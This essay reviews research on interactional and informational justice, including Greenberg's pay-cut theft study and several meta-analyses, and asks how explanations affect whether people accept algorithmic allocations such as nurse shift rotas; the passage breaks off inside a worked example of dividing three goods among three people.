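# Interactional and informational justice: how explanations affect the acceptance of algorithmic resource allocation

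## What interactional justice is and how it is measured

Interactional justice, a concept from organisational psychology, is the perceived fairness of how decision makers treat and inform people when they carry out a decision. It has two parts. Interpersonal justice concerns politeness, dignity and respect, and informational justice concerns whether people received a truthful, thorough and timely explanation of the procedure and the outcome. Psychologists introduced the concept in 1986 after studying how companies recruit staff, and have since applied it to performance reviews, pay rises, layoffs and other decisions that can leave people with less than they wanted. Software now makes some of these decisions, and explanations may not have the same effect when it does.

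Suppose a hospital uses software to assign weekend shifts. Nurses enter the days they would like off, the program sets these requests against the number of staff each ward needs, and a manager sends out the result. One nurse asked for no weekend nights and gets three in a month. She may have four separate questions about this:

- Is three a fair number, given what her colleagues got? This is a question of distributive justice, the perceived fairness of who gets what.
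- Did the program handle everyone's requests by the same rule and with correct information, and could she state her case? This concerns procedural justice, the perceived fairness of the process that led to the decision.
- Did the manager treat her with respect when she asked about it? This concerns interpersonal justice.
- Did anyone tell her honestly how the program works and why she got these nights, early enough for her to arrange childcare? This concerns informational justice.

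She may think three nights is fair and still object that nobody told her until the Friday before. All four questions differ from outcome favourability, which is whether she got what she wanted. Colquitt, in *Organizational Justice* (2012), points to hundreds of studies in which people's sense of fairness was distinct from how favourable or satisfying they found the outcome.

### How the four kinds came about

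Research on fairness at work began with shares. In 1965 the psychologist J. Stacy Adams argued that people care less about the absolute size of what they receive than about whether it is fair. They judge this, Adams thought, by comparing themselves with somebody else. An allocation between persons A and B is equitable when

O_A / I_A = O_B / I_B

where O stands for what a person gets out of the work and I for what he or she puts in, such as effort, education or experience. By this rule, a nurse who works twice the hours of a colleague would expect twice as many of the shifts that everybody wants. The formula looks objective, but Adams was clear that people fill in its terms subjectively, as Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues (2001), in *Justice at the Millennium*, note. Other researchers added equality and need as rules that people find fair in other settings, for example equality where harmony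 in the group matters most.

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied the process of resolving disputes through simulated legal cases, which they summarised in a 1975 book. They distinguished the stage at which the parties present evidence from the stage at which somebody gives a verdict. Participants were willing to leave the verdict to a third party as long as they controlled how they presented their case. Thibaut and Walker called this process control, and later researchers often call it voice. According to Bobocel and Gosse, in *Procedural Justice* (2015), researchers have repeatedly found that voice makes people rate a procedure as fairer and accept its outcome more readily, even when they did not want that outcome. Thibaut and Walker proposed that people want to speak because speaking may get them a better result.

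Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who worked on the allocation of rewards, took the idea out of the courtroom. In 1980 he proposed six criteria for a fair allocation procedure:

- consistency: the procedure works in the same way for everyone and over time
- bias suppression: self-interest and preconceptions do not steer it
- accuracy: it relies on good information
- correctability: there is a way to reverse a wrong decision
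- representativeness: it reflects the concerns of all the groups that the decision affects
- ethicality: it fits the moral standards of the people concerned.

Bobocel and Gosse point out that most of this was speculation at the time, because hardly anyone had studied procedures for dividing rewards. Later work supported much of it. In 1986 the management scholar Jerald Greenberg asked managers to describe what made their own performance reviews fair or unfair. Several answers, such as consistent standards and the chance to appeal, matched Leventhal's criteria. Others, including two-way communication, were not on his list.

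Leventhal's list has no criterion for explaining a decision or for being civil about it. Bies and Moag supplied both in 1986. They had been looking at recruitment, where candidates meet a company mainly through the people who interview them and hire or reject them. They observed that a decision involves an interaction as well as an outcome and a procedure, because somebody has to carry out the procedure, face to face or by letter. They called the fairness of that interaction interactional justice, and held that it depends on respect, propriety, truthfulness and justification.

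In 1993, Greenberg grouped respect and propriety as interpersonal justice, and truthfulness and justification as informational justice. He argued that the two are logically distinct and work differently. Sensitive treatment makes people feel better about a bad outcome, while an explanation mostly changes how they see the procedure, because it gives them the information they need to judge it. If Greenberg was right, a full and honest explanation of a poor procedure should not improve people's opinion of that procedure.

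### The questionnaire

For some years researchers wrote their own survey items, which made their results hard to compare. Robert Moorman's widely used 1991 scale included items on voice and bias under interactional justice, although these ideas came from Thibaut and Walker and from Leventhal. Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire kept closer to the original definitions and became the standard.

For interpersonal justice, respondents rate how far the person who carried out the procedure was polite, treated them with dignity and respect, and refrained from improper remarks. For informational justice, they rate how far the person was candid, explained the procedure thoroughly, gave reasonable explanations, passed on details in good time and adapted the communication to their individual needs. Researchers call this an indirect measure because the items don't use the word "fair" and instead record whether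 people think the decision maker kept to certain rules. In a direct measure, people rate how fair something was.

Colquitt tested the questionnaire on a university sample and a workplace sample. A model with four separate kinds of justice fitted the answers better than models with one, two or three. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2010), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, repeated the test in the public sector and also found support for four kinds, along with signs of a fifth for voice. A 2015 extension, which *Current directions in organizational justice* describes, added items on the violation of justice rules, so that the survey can detect insults as well as a lack of courtesy.

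These items are worded for rating a person. In the hospital example, the nurse could be rating the manager who forwarded the rota, the hospital that bought the software, or the software itself, and her answers might differ a good deal depending on which she had in mind. Anyone who uses the questionnaire to study an algorithm has to decide which of these respondents should rate.

### Whether it is a separate kind of justice

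Bies and Moag presented interactional justice as a third kind of justice, alongside distributive and procedural justice. Bies withdrew that position in a 1990 chapter with Tom Tyler, and many researchers followed, treating explanation and courtesy as the social side of procedural justice. For example, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, count clear reasons and dignified treatment as the interpersonal aspect of a fair procedure for allocating resources.

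If a survey combines consistency, voice, courtesy and explanation into one score for "fair procedure", researchers can't tell from the score whether people were responding to the procedure or to the explanation they got of it. This distinction matters for algorithms because the same program can run with or without an explanation.

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, allow a test. Colquitt and colleagues combined 183 studies in 2001, and Colquitt, Scott and colleagues combined 493 samples in *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (2013). The table gives the correlations between the four kinds of justice, before correction for imprecise measurement. A correlation of 1 would mean that two ratings always move together. By the usual rule of thumb, .10 is weak, .30 moderate and .50 strong.

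| Pair | 2001 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal and informational | .57 | .64 |
| Interpersonal and procedural | .56 | .50 |
| Informational and procedural | .51 | .51 |
| Distributive and procedural | .48 | .51 |
| Informational and distributive | .39 | .39 |
| Interpersonal and distributive | .38 | .37 |

Nearly everyone in the field treats distributive and procedural justice as separate. In the 2001 data, the two parts of interactional justice were not significantly more closely related to procedural justice than distributive justice was. Colquitt and colleagues took this as evidence that these two parts are also separate from procedural justice. Based on these figures, Bies did not need to retract his claim that interactional justice is separate. Colquitt and colleagues also found 35 studies that mixed several kinds of justice in a single scale, and called for a moratorium on the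 practice.

The 2013 figures make Greenberg's division between interpersonal and informational justice look less secure. In 2001 the correlation between the two was not significantly higher than the correlation between procedural and distributive justice. By 2013 it was .64 against .51, and the margins of error no longer overlapped. People who find a manager respectful tend to find the same manager informative. Colquitt had already warned in 2012 that such overlap can make estimates of each kind's separate effect vary sharply between studies, or even change sign. Surveys are therefore a weak tool for isolating the effect of an explanation, and an experiment that varies the explanation while holding courtesy constant is much better.

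Colquitt and colleagues also tested how much each concept adds to predictions of how fair people think a procedure is. Process control accounted for 26% of the variation between people, and Leventhal's criteria for another 21%. Interpersonal and informational justice together added 6%, most of it from interpersonal justice. When distributive justice was also included, informational justice added too little to matter in practice. These results probably understate the effect of explanations, because people often learn from an explanation whether a procedure was consistent and accurate. Part of the explanation's effect may therefore already be counted in ratings of consistency and accuracy.

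### What the two parts predict

In the 2001 data, informational justice was a good predictor of what people thought of those in charge and a modest predictor of how satisfied they were with their outcomes. It correlated at .58 with evaluations of a particular authority, such as a supervisor, at .42 with evaluations of management in general, at .43 with trust, and at .27 with outcome satisfaction. When Colquitt and colleagues entered all four kinds of justice at once, informational justice was the strongest predictor of how people evaluated management in general, but it barely predicted outcome satisfaction, with a coefficient of .02 against .54 for distributive justice.

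Interpersonal justice correlated at .57 with people's evaluation of a particular authority but at only .20 with their evaluation of management. Its correlation with negative reactions such as theft and retaliation was −.30, about the same as that of informational justice.

Bies and Moag expected people to use interactional justice to decide how to react to a boss, and procedural justice to decide how to react to the organisation. The result for management goes against this, since explanations were tied to the standing of the whole organisation. An explanation may therefore matter even where no boss made the decision, though the theory and the measures were built around human authorities.

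In the 2013 meta-analysis, informational justice correlated at .30 with voluntary helpfulness at work, at −.23 with harmful conduct such as theft or sabotage, and at only .13 with job performance. Colquitt and colleagues also found little support for two common assumptions. The first was that an organisation's fairness matters most for attitudes and behaviour towards the organisation, and a supervisor's fairness for those towards the supervisor. This pattern appeared clearly in 3 of 36 comparisons. The second was that fairness in a single event counts for less than the general fairness of a boss or employer, and mostly it did not. The second finding is useful for allocation, where the question is often about one rota or one rejected application.

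Fairness that people attributed to a supervisor also tended to predict more than fairness they attributed to the organisation, which is less encouraging for allocation by software. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that people may see a supervisor's fairness as more of a choice, and so as more deserving of something in return, or may notice it more.

In many of the studies behind these figures, the same people rated both the fairness and the outcome, often in one sitting, which can inflate the correlation. It is also impossible to tell from a correlation alone whether good explanations improve people's view of their manager or whether people who like their manager rate the explanations more generously. Experiments on bad outcomes give firmer evidence that explanations change reactions.

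### Allocation algorithms and perceived fairness

An allocation algorithm is a computer procedure that divides a limited resource among people based on their claims, needs or preferences. It may use machine learning or follow a few fixed rules. Either way, it requires information about the people, limits on the resource, and a standard for choosing between possible divisions.

The choice of standard affects who gets what. Suppose six nurses have to cover twelve weekend nights. A program designed to divide the nights equally gives each nurse two. A program designed to refuse as few requests for time off as possible may give five to a nurse who asked for little, and fewer to colleagues who asked for a lot. Either rota can be defended, and anyone with the data can check whether the program met its standard. Actual fairness here means that an allocation and the procedure behind it meet a stated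 standard, whatever the people concerned believe.

Organisational psychologists study perceived fairness, which is whether people believe a decision is fair. As Colquitt and colleagues explain, researchers in this field call an act just if most people perceive it to be so. They use this definition because philosophers have never agreed on a single standard, and researchers can survey perceptions without one. But such a survey cannot show whether an allocation is fair by any other standard. The five nights may follow the hospital's published rule exactly and still strike the nurse as outrageous. Two nights each may seem fair to everyone until somebody learns that the manager edits the rota by hand for friends.

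The gap between the concept and its measurement is widest for truthfulness. Informational justice requires a truthful explanation, but the questionnaire records only whether the recipient thought it was truthful. A nurse who gets a false but plausible explanation of the rota has no way to check it and may give it the highest rating for candour. A high score is therefore good evidence that an explanation convinced people, but someone has to examine the program to find out whether the explanation was truthful.

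### How researchers measure acceptance

Acceptance means agreeing to a decision or complying with it. Studies use the word for several things, and it is worth checking which one a given study recorded:

- stated agreement, where people rate how acceptable a decision is or how willing they are to go along with it
- intention to use, where they say whether they would rely on the system again or would prefer another
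- compliance, where researchers observe whether people do what the decision requires, such as turning up for the shift
- appeals, which include complaints, requests for review and legal claims
- quitting, or the intention to quit.

These measures can give conflicting results. A nurse who needs the wage will turn up for a shift she considers unjust. A hospital may receive no appeals because its staff are content, or because they have no outcome control, meaning no power to change or appeal a decision after it is made. A good explanation could even increase appeals if it reveals an error that people can cite. Quitting means losing a wage, so it depends on what other jobs are available.

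The meta-analyses provide little evidence on most of this. The nearest measure in the 2001 data is withdrawal, which combines absence, neglect of work and leaving the job, and covers intentions as well as behaviour. Its correlation with informational justice was −.21, across eight studies with 1,692 people, against −.41 for distributive justice. A correlation of −.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation in withdrawal between people. Neither meta-analysis pooled results on acceptance of a particular decision, so evidence on that has to come from individual studies. Colquitt and colleagues found a 1998 study by Tyler and others on whether people in a dispute would accept a third party's solution, but excluded it because it did not fit the relationships they were pooling.

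## Why explanations make bad outcomes easier to accept

Research on how people look for causes suggests that they ask why mainly when something is bad or unexpected. A nurse who gets three weekend nights she didn't want will probably ask how the scheduling program chose them, while a colleague who got the weekends she asked for has little reason to wonder. An explanation should therefore make the most difference to the people who fare worst in an allocation.

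Brockner and Wiesenfeld tested a broader version of this idea in a review of 45 samples. They claim that the fairness of a process, in which they include clear reasons and respectful treatment, matters most when the outcome is bad. In symbols:

R = a + bP + cO − dPO

Here R is a person's reaction to the decision, P is how fair the process was, O is how favourable the outcome was, and b, c and d are positive numbers. Making the process one unit fairer improves the reaction by b − dO, which shrinks as the outcome gets better. The effect of the outcome is c − dP, so people mind a bad outcome less when the process is fair.

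In some of the samples, people rated a particular decision. For example, people whose lawsuits had gone to arbitration said whether they accepted the decision, and employees in Hong Kong and the United States rated how willingly they would go along with a supervisor's solution to a problem at work. In both cases, the fairness of the process mattered more to those who did badly. The same can be true of explanations alone. Among 597 retail employees who had kept their jobs in a round of layoffs, a clear explanation affected commitment and plans to leave more when people expected poor severance terms if they were laid off themselves.

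The review gives the direction of the effect but not its size, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld decided the studies measured reactions too different for a meta-analysis. Some of the evidence is also weak. In a study of 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, only 5 of 18 possible tests showed a significant interaction. Several other studies found none, and in a few the outcome mattered more when the process was fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did rule out one simple alternative explanation, that people pleased with their outcome already give the highest possible ratings. In most studies, these people's ratings were well below the maximum.

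### Three theories

Fairness theory, which the psychologists Robert Folger and Russell Cropanzano developed, is about blame. As Cropanzano, Byrne and colleagues (2001), in *Moral Virtues, Fairness Heuristics, Social Entities, and Other Denizens of Organizational Justice*, describe it, people compare what happened with what might have happened and ask three questions:

1. Would I have been better off otherwise? The nurse pictures a rota with no weekend nights. The more easily she can picture it, the worse her own looks.
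2. Could they have acted differently? If half the ward was off sick, the manager may have had no other way to cover the shifts.
3. Should they have acted differently? This is a moral question. The manager may have broken a promise or done a friend a favour.

She considers the rota unjust only if she answers yes to all three questions, which she can take in any order. An explanation can change any of the answers, but Colquitt links informational justice mainly to the second question, because explanations are often meant to show that nobody had a choice.

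Folger's early experiments support the idea that explanations reduce blame. In 1983 and 1986, he and his colleagues changed the rules of a task in a way that left every student with a bad result. Half the students believed they would have done better under the old rules, and half believed they would have done no better. The researchers gave some students a good reason for the change. Students resented the result most when they believed the old rules would have helped them and nobody had justified the new ones. In the 1983 experiment, with 60 students, this pattern appeared for anger and resentment but not for dissatisfaction. An explanation may therefore stop people being angry with somebody without making them more satisfied with the result.

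Fairness heuristic theory starts from a different problem. Anyone who joins an organisation gives others some power over them and can't be sure that they won't abuse it. According to Lind and van den Bos, the psychologists behind the theory, people deal with this by taking a shortcut:

1. A new nurse wants to know whether she can trust the hospital, but she has too little evidence to tell.
2. She uses whatever she learns about fairness as a substitute and quickly forms a general impression. This often rests on procedures, because she sees those before she sees many outcomes and may never find out what her colleagues requested.
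3. From then on, the impression affects how she interprets new events, including the reasons she gets for a bad rota.

According to the relational view, which Lind and Tyler set out in 1988 as group value theory, people learn from their treatment whether a group values them. Taking the time to explain a decision to someone shows that they are worth the trouble. This can make a bad outcome easier to accept even if the explanation contains nothing useful and will not improve any future rota.

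The three theories lead to different expectations. Suppose the manager gives the nurse a correct and complete explanation in a curt email. This should help a good deal according to fairness theory, because she learns that nobody had a choice. It should help much less according to the relational view, because she infers from the tone that she isn't valued much. A warm message without reasons should help little according to fairness theory and much more according to the relational view. According to fairness heuristic theory, the timing of the explanation matters most. An explanation in her first month could shape her whole impression of the hospital, while after two years of grievances she may not believe it.

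Researchers have rarely tested the theories against each other. Bobocel and Zdaniuk (2005), in *How Can Explanations Be Used to Foster Organizational Justice?*, found that most studies measured whether explanations work and few examined the psychological steps between an explanation and its effect, so the same results fit several theories. The evidence on timing is mixed. Cropanzano and colleagues cite work in which people gave more weight to the information they received first. But in four Dutch experiments in Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, with about 80 students each, the accuracy of the procedure mattered more after a bad result than after a good one, whether students learned about the procedure before or after the result.

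*Cognitions and Emotions* (Farthing, 2011), a master's thesis with two laboratory studies, is the most specific test of fairness theory. Farthing pointed out that earlier researchers had mostly varied explanations, which are only a rough stand-in for whether somebody had a choice. The thesis instead varied the harm, the choice and the moral breach directly. Harm together with a moral breach had the strongest effect on perceived fairness, anger and behaviour, for both victims and onlookers. Whether the person responsible could have acted differently had little effect. If this holds more widely, saying "we had no choice" may be less useful than the theory implies, and people may be listening mainly for signs that somebody behaved badly.

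### Excuses, justifications and apologies

Explanations for a bad outcome differ in whether the speaker admits that it is bad and whether he or she takes responsibility for it. Bobocel and Zdaniuk use these two distinctions to separate the main types:

| Type | Admits the outcome is bad | Accepts responsibility | What the manager might tell the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | Yes | No | "Four people are off sick and I have to cover the ward." |
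| Justification | No, or plays it down | Yes | "I put experienced nurses on at weekends because it's safer for patients." |
| Apology | Yes | Yes | "I overlooked your request, and I'm sorry." |

A justification can appeal to a higher goal, in this case patient safety, or to a comparison that makes the outcome look better, such as the five nights that nurses on another ward had to work. A manager who tells the nurse that the program assigned the nights is making an excuse. The excuse may be weak, because somebody at the hospital chose the program and could perhaps have overruled it.

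In research on personal relationships, apologies do most to calm a conflict, followed by excuses, while justifications tend to inflame it because they dispute the victim's view of what happened. Results from organisations are less consistent. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe a 1981 experiment in which nursing supervisors punished poor performance less after an apology, but a second experiment did not replicate this. Two later studies found that apologies reduced perceived injustice less than justifications did. Customers in a 1996 study of company responses to product complaints preferred apologies and justifications to excuses.

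The customer study's results may differ because of when people heard the explanation. By the time customers write to a company, they have usually decided who is to blame, so an excuse comes too late. Bobocel and Zdaniuk suggest that justifications may work best while people are still deciding whether they have suffered an injury, excuses while they are deciding whom to blame, and apologies after that. They offer this as an idea for future research, and suspect that people go through these stages too quickly for it to be easy to match the explanation to the stage.

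### The pay-cut study

The best-known field evidence comes from *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990). After losing two large contracts, a manufacturer in the American Midwest decided to cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants rather than lay anyone off. A third plant, which did not work on those contracts, kept full pay. None of the employees belonged to a union. After deciding on the cuts, the company asked Greenberg to study their effects. He chose at random which of the two plants would get a full explanation.

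At plant A, the company president spoke to employees for about 90 minutes. He told them that the pay cut would apply to everyone there, including him, that it would prevent layoffs, and that he had considered every alternative. He showed charts of the company's cash flow, spent about an hour on questions and repeatedly said how sorry he was. At plant B, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes. He mentioned the lost contracts and the ten-week limit but expressed no regret, and offered to answer one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane. Employees at both plants were given a reason for the cut, so the study compares a full explanation with a thin one rather than with no explanation.

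Greenberg followed the plants for ten weeks before the cut, ten during it and ten after. To estimate theft, headquarters staff counted tools and supplies each week and calculated the percentage missing without a legitimate reason. They did not know what Greenberg expected to find. Employees also rated the fairness of their pay every two weeks, and 143 completed every questionnaire.

| | Plant A: full explanation | Plant B: thin explanation | Plant C: no cut |
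|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at the start | 64 | 53 | 66 |
| Employees with complete questionnaires | 55 | 30 | 58 |
| Theft during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Pay fairness before the cut (scale of 20 to 90) | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Pay fairness during the cut | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |

Theft did not differ significantly between the plants before or after the cut. During the cut, theft was 5.2 percentage points higher at plant B than at plant C, and 2.0 points higher at plant A than at plant C. If the plants were otherwise alike, the full explanation at plant A prevented about three-fifths of the extra theft. It may also have reduced resignations, since 12 of the 13 employees who resigned during the cut worked at plant B, where they made up 23% of the staff.

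Theft rose at plant A during the pay cut, even though employees there did not rate their pay as significantly less fair. Anyone looking only at the questionnaires would have concluded that the explanation had solved the problem. The ratings also exclude people who resigned, so they probably omit some of the angriest employees at plant B.

The study has two serious weaknesses, and Greenberg acknowledges both. Employees at plant A got more information, but they also heard more remorse from a more senior speaker, in a longer meeting with more time for questions. Any of these could have made the difference. They were also told that the alternative was layoffs and that the president was taking the same pay cut. According to fairness theory, the prospect of layoffs makes a better alternative harder to imagine, and the president's own pay cut makes it harder to accuse the president of wrongdoing.

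The other weakness is that Greenberg assigned the two explanations to whole plants rather than to individual employees, so only one plant received each explanation. Employees at plant B may already have been more tolerant of theft, or less inclined to believe that the cut would end after ten weeks. The significance tests for theft don't rule this out, because they show that the differences were large compared with ordinary week-to-week variation, but not how much two plants would differ anyway. Greenberg also couldn't tell who stole. Employees who resigned may have taken things on their way out, or the thieves may have been people who had no other job to go to.

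The evidence is also difficult to re-examine, because the company kept the president's charts and insisted on destroying the films Greenberg had made of both meetings. Before the films were destroyed, Greenberg showed them to 112 students, nearly all of whom agreed that the speaker at plant A gave more information and showed more remorse.

### Information and sensitivity

Three years later, in *Stealing in the Name of Justice*, Greenberg (1993) studied theft again, this time in a laboratory, where he could vary information and sensitivity separately. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 102 students did a clerical task, and some were paid less than their work deserved. Greenberg varied how valid the information about the basis for their pay was and how much social sensitivity the experimenter showed when telling them about it. He measured theft by how much money students took that was not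 rightfully theirs.

Underpaid students stole more when they were given poor information, and also when the experimenter was insensitive. Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that the two effects were additive, so good information and sensitive treatment each reduced theft, and the two together reduced it most. This supports Greenberg's view that informational and interpersonal justice work separately, and it is a problem for any theory in which only one of them matters.

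The experiment had eight combinations of pay, information and sensitivity, with only about 13 students in each. It is also somewhat unclear what the information condition varied, because Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe it in one place as the validity of the information and in another as the validity of the method for judging students' performance. If the method seemed better, students may have been reacting to a fairer procedure and not only to a fuller explanation of it.

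Greenberg found the same pattern outside the laboratory in a larger 1994 study of 732 clerical employees at a financial services company that had introduced a smoking ban. The ban was hardest on heavy smokers, and both thorough information and sensitive treatment made more difference to them than to light smokers and nonsmokers. Greenberg measured acceptance by commitment to the company, intention to leave and the perceived fairness of the ban. These measures do not show whether anyone stopped smoking at work.

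A study of a pay freeze at a manufacturing plant, also from 1994, is closer to the original pay cut. A year into the freeze, some of the plant's salaried employees attended workshops where they learned how the decision had been made, that it applied to everyone and that senior managers had tried to take their concerns into account. Among employees who did not attend, those under the most financial strain trusted management least, but strain made no difference to trust or commitment among those who attended. Brockner and Wiesenfeld suggest a self-interested reason. People who believe that a company makes decisions fairly may expect to do better next time, and so worry less about the present. This reason would apply less well to a single decision, such as who gets the last place on a course.

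### Pooled results

In *To Justify or Excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, Shaw, Wild and Colquitt (2003) found that explanations had strong effects on perceived fairness, cooperation, retaliation and withdrawal. Explanations had more effect after unfavourable outcomes, which is consistent with Brockner and Wiesenfeld's claim. However, Bobocel and Zdaniuk note that the analysis seems to have combined studies of whether an outcome was bad with studies of how bad it was.

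PLANSPONSOR's *Employees Prefer Excuses Over Justifications*, a trade-press article on the research, reports that employees were about 43% less likely to retaliate against an unpleasant decision if they received an adequate explanation. Retaliation included theft, but also complaints, anger, blame and stress, most of which cost an employer much less, so the figure does not mean that theft fell by 43%.

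Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that excuses worked better than justifications. They had predicted this from fairness theory, because an excuse addresses whether the decision maker could have acted differently. Farthing later found that this question hardly mattered, which makes the interpretation less certain. Excuses may instead work better because the person giving one admits that the outcome is bad. A manager who blames a staff shortage agrees with the nurse that three weekend nights are too many, whereas one who justifies them by patient safety is telling her that she should not mind.

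These results concern both whether people received an explanation, which researchers can control in an experiment, and explanation adequacy, which is the recipient's own judgement that the explanation is sufficient and credible. As with other survey ratings, a high adequacy score may partly reflect goodwill the recipient already had.

Managers' own behaviour can also distort survey results. In a 1998 study that Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe, MBA students who imagined a layoff caused by their own mismanagement planned to spend less time explaining it than those who imagined one forced by outside conditions. If real managers behave the same way, good explanations will tend to accompany decisions that were easier to defend, and employees may be responding to the decision as much as to the explanation.

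*Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis of 26 samples, with 3,481 people in total, from research on job applicants. It included only experiments and quasi-experiments (studies that compare groups without fully random assignment). Explanations improved applicants' views of the organisation and of the fairness of selection. The effect on fairness was larger in the field than in the laboratory, which gives some reassurance about the experiments with students. It was also larger for personality tests than for tests of cognitive ability.

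Explanations also raised applicants' motivation to take the test and their scores on cognitive ability tests. So an explanation given before the test can affect the outcome as well as applicants' opinion of it. When jobs are limited, this could change who gets one, and an employer that explains the test to only some applicants would give them an advantage.

### Adequacy and sincerity

In the earliest studies, Bies and colleagues found that explanations helped only if people considered them adequate and sincere, and Bobocel and Zdaniuk report that many later studies found the same. They describe adequacy and sincerity as the link between what a manager says and how employees respond. In *The Effects of Explanations on Negative Reactions to Deceit*, Shapiro (1991) told students that somebody had deceived them and then gave them one of three types of explanation. How much this reduced their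 disapproval and their wish to punish depended on the type of explanation and how much the deceit had harmed them, but also on whether they found the explanation adequate and the person honest.

Several things make people more likely to judge an explanation adequate:

- detail about how and why somebody reached the decision
- information about the person's own case
- a speaker who shows concern
- delivery in person, which in one study increased the effect of both detail and concern compared with a written message.

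Prompt explanations may also help. Researchers who submitted articles to a psychology journal thought the editors' decisions were fairer when the decisions came sooner. In the study of customer complaints, though, customers' satisfaction with the speed of a company's reply made a difference, but the actual speed did not.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the listener's past experience. A 1999 survey at a hospital that was giving its nurses more responsibility asked whether they believed management's reasons for the change. Nurses who trusted management were more likely to believe the reasons, and so were nurses whose colleagues believed them. Fairness heuristic theory would predict this, since people's existing impressions affect how they hear a new explanation. The same explanation can therefore work better on some wards than on others. Davidson and Friedman found that an excuse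 did not reduce perceived injustice among Black respondents who read about the mistreatment of a Black person. They attributed this to the respondents' own experience of injustice and their identification with the victim.

Adequacy and sincerity are hard to separate in practice. People tend to think a speaker who gives a detailed explanation is honest, and they may take regret in the speaker's voice as a sign that the reasons are good. Bobocel and colleagues proposed in 1997 that this depends on how much thought people give to an explanation. If they have the time and motivation to think it through, the quality of the arguments should count for more. Otherwise they may go by the number of arguments, the speaker's expertise or what everyone else seems to think. By 2005 this proposal had still not been properly tested.

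### When an explanation does harm

Skarlicki, Folger and Gee (2004), in *When Social Accounts Backfire*, tested how people respond to courtesy without reasons. Participants received a low offer in an ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or reject the proposal. Before the offer, some received a polite message or an apology, and others received no message. Those who got a message suspected manipulation, so they thought the offer was less fair than the others did, rejected it more often and did more to punish the person who made it.

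Acceptance in this experiment meant taking the money, so the result is more than a change in opinion. It also counts against a simple version of the relational view, that any sign of respect makes a poor share easier to accept. Defenders of that view could reply that people did not see the message as a sign of respect.

The result seems to conflict with Greenberg's 1993 finding that sensitivity helped even without good information. One difference is that the person who makes a low offer in an ultimatum game keeps the rest, so kind words look like part of the tactic. Greenberg's experimenter had no such obvious motive. Organisations that save money by giving people less may well look more like the person making the low offer than like the experimenter.

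An inadequate explanation can make a decision seem less fair than no explanation would. In a 1996 experiment by Bobocel and Farrell, onlookers judged a diversity policy less fair if they read an inadequate excuse for it than if they read no explanation. Farthing reports that the meta-analysis by Shaw, Wild and Colquitt also found that a missing explanation led people to perceive injustice and an inadequate one made it worse. A possible reason, from fairness theory, is that an unconvincing excuse fails to show that the manager had no choice and gives employees a new complaint, that the manager tried to mislead them.

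Even an excuse that people believe can harm their view of the person who gives it. In another study, participants who imagined that their manager had refused a request found him more likeable if he shifted responsibility to others, but they also thought he was a weaker leader.

Good explanations can hurt the person who receives them. Bobocel and Zdaniuk describe studies in which rejected job applicants had less confidence in their own abilities after an adequate explanation. If the selection was fair, they could no longer blame the procedure and were more likely to blame themselves. Details about the applicant's own case made the effect stronger. Similarly, a 1995 study of laid-off workers found that those who had belonged to a programme that encouraged open communication with management thought the process was better than those who had not. They also blamed themselves more, although few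 in either group blamed themselves much.

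## What there is to explain in an algorithmic allocation

The company president who spoke at plant A could give his reasons because he had made the decision. A hospital that assigns shifts by software has to work out the reasons from a calculation, much of which concerns other people.

A loan decision is easier to explain than an allocation when it depends only on the applicant's own file. If a bank lends to everyone who earns at least 30,000 a year, it can tell a refused applicant that she earns only 28,000. A nurse's rota may depend on her colleagues' requests as well as her own. She could make the same requests two months in a row and get no weekend nights in the first month and three in the second, because four colleagues asked for the same weekends off the second time. Some yes-or-no decisions are also allocations. A student who doesn't get one of 20 scholarships receives much the same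 letter as the loan applicant, but was refused because 20 other people ranked higher.

Because each share depends on everyone else's claims, the hospital usually can't tell the nurse that her rota is the best one for her. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Justifying Social-Choice Mechanism Outcome for Improving Participant Satisfaction*, point out that most research on explaining software is about convincing users that a decision is best by a goal they accept. A decision that covers several people with conflicting goals is not the best for some of them, so the explanation has to appeal to something else, such as fairness or the welfare of the group.

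The number of alternatives also makes an allocation hard to explain. Six nurses can cover twelve weekend nights, one nurse a night, in 6^12, or about 2.2 billion, ways. A nurse who asks why she couldn't have had a better rota could be asking about almost any of them.

Advice can also stop working once many people follow it. If the hospital tells every nurse that she would have got a weekend off by asking for the second one instead of the first, they may all ask for the second one next month, and many would be refused. By contrast, a loan applicant who raises her income to 30,000 gets the loan however many others do the same.

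### What an organisation can disclose

An explanation of an allocation can draw on five kinds of information:

- the standard of fairness, such as equal numbers of nights or as few refused requests as possible
- the person's own inputs, such as her requests, contract hours and qualifications
- other people's claims, such as who else asked for the same weekends
- the calculation that leads from the inputs to the rota
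- what would have changed the result, such as a different request or one more nurse on the ward.

A rule explanation describes how the algorithm works in general and what standard of fairness it follows. The hospital can write it once and give it to everybody because it doesn't depend on any one person's case. An outcome explanation describes why a particular person received their share. It requires that person's inputs and usually some information about other people's claims.

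Each kind of information lets the nurse check or challenge a different part of the allocation. If she sees her inputs, she can tell if the hospital has recorded the wrong contract hours. If she knows the standard, she can argue that the hospital should have chosen another one. To check that the program followed its standard, she or someone she trusts would need the whole calculation, including her colleagues' requests.

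### A division between three people

Ana, Ben and Cleo have to divide three goods, A, B and C, among themselves, and each good must go whole to one person. Each of them spreads 100 points over the goods to show how much they value each one.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Cleo | 40 | 25 | 35 |

Suppose the program looks for the division with the highest product of everyone's points. There are 27 ways to give three goods to three people. In 21 of them somebody gets nothing, which makes the product zero. The other six are:

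| Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80) | B (30) | C (35) | 84,000 |
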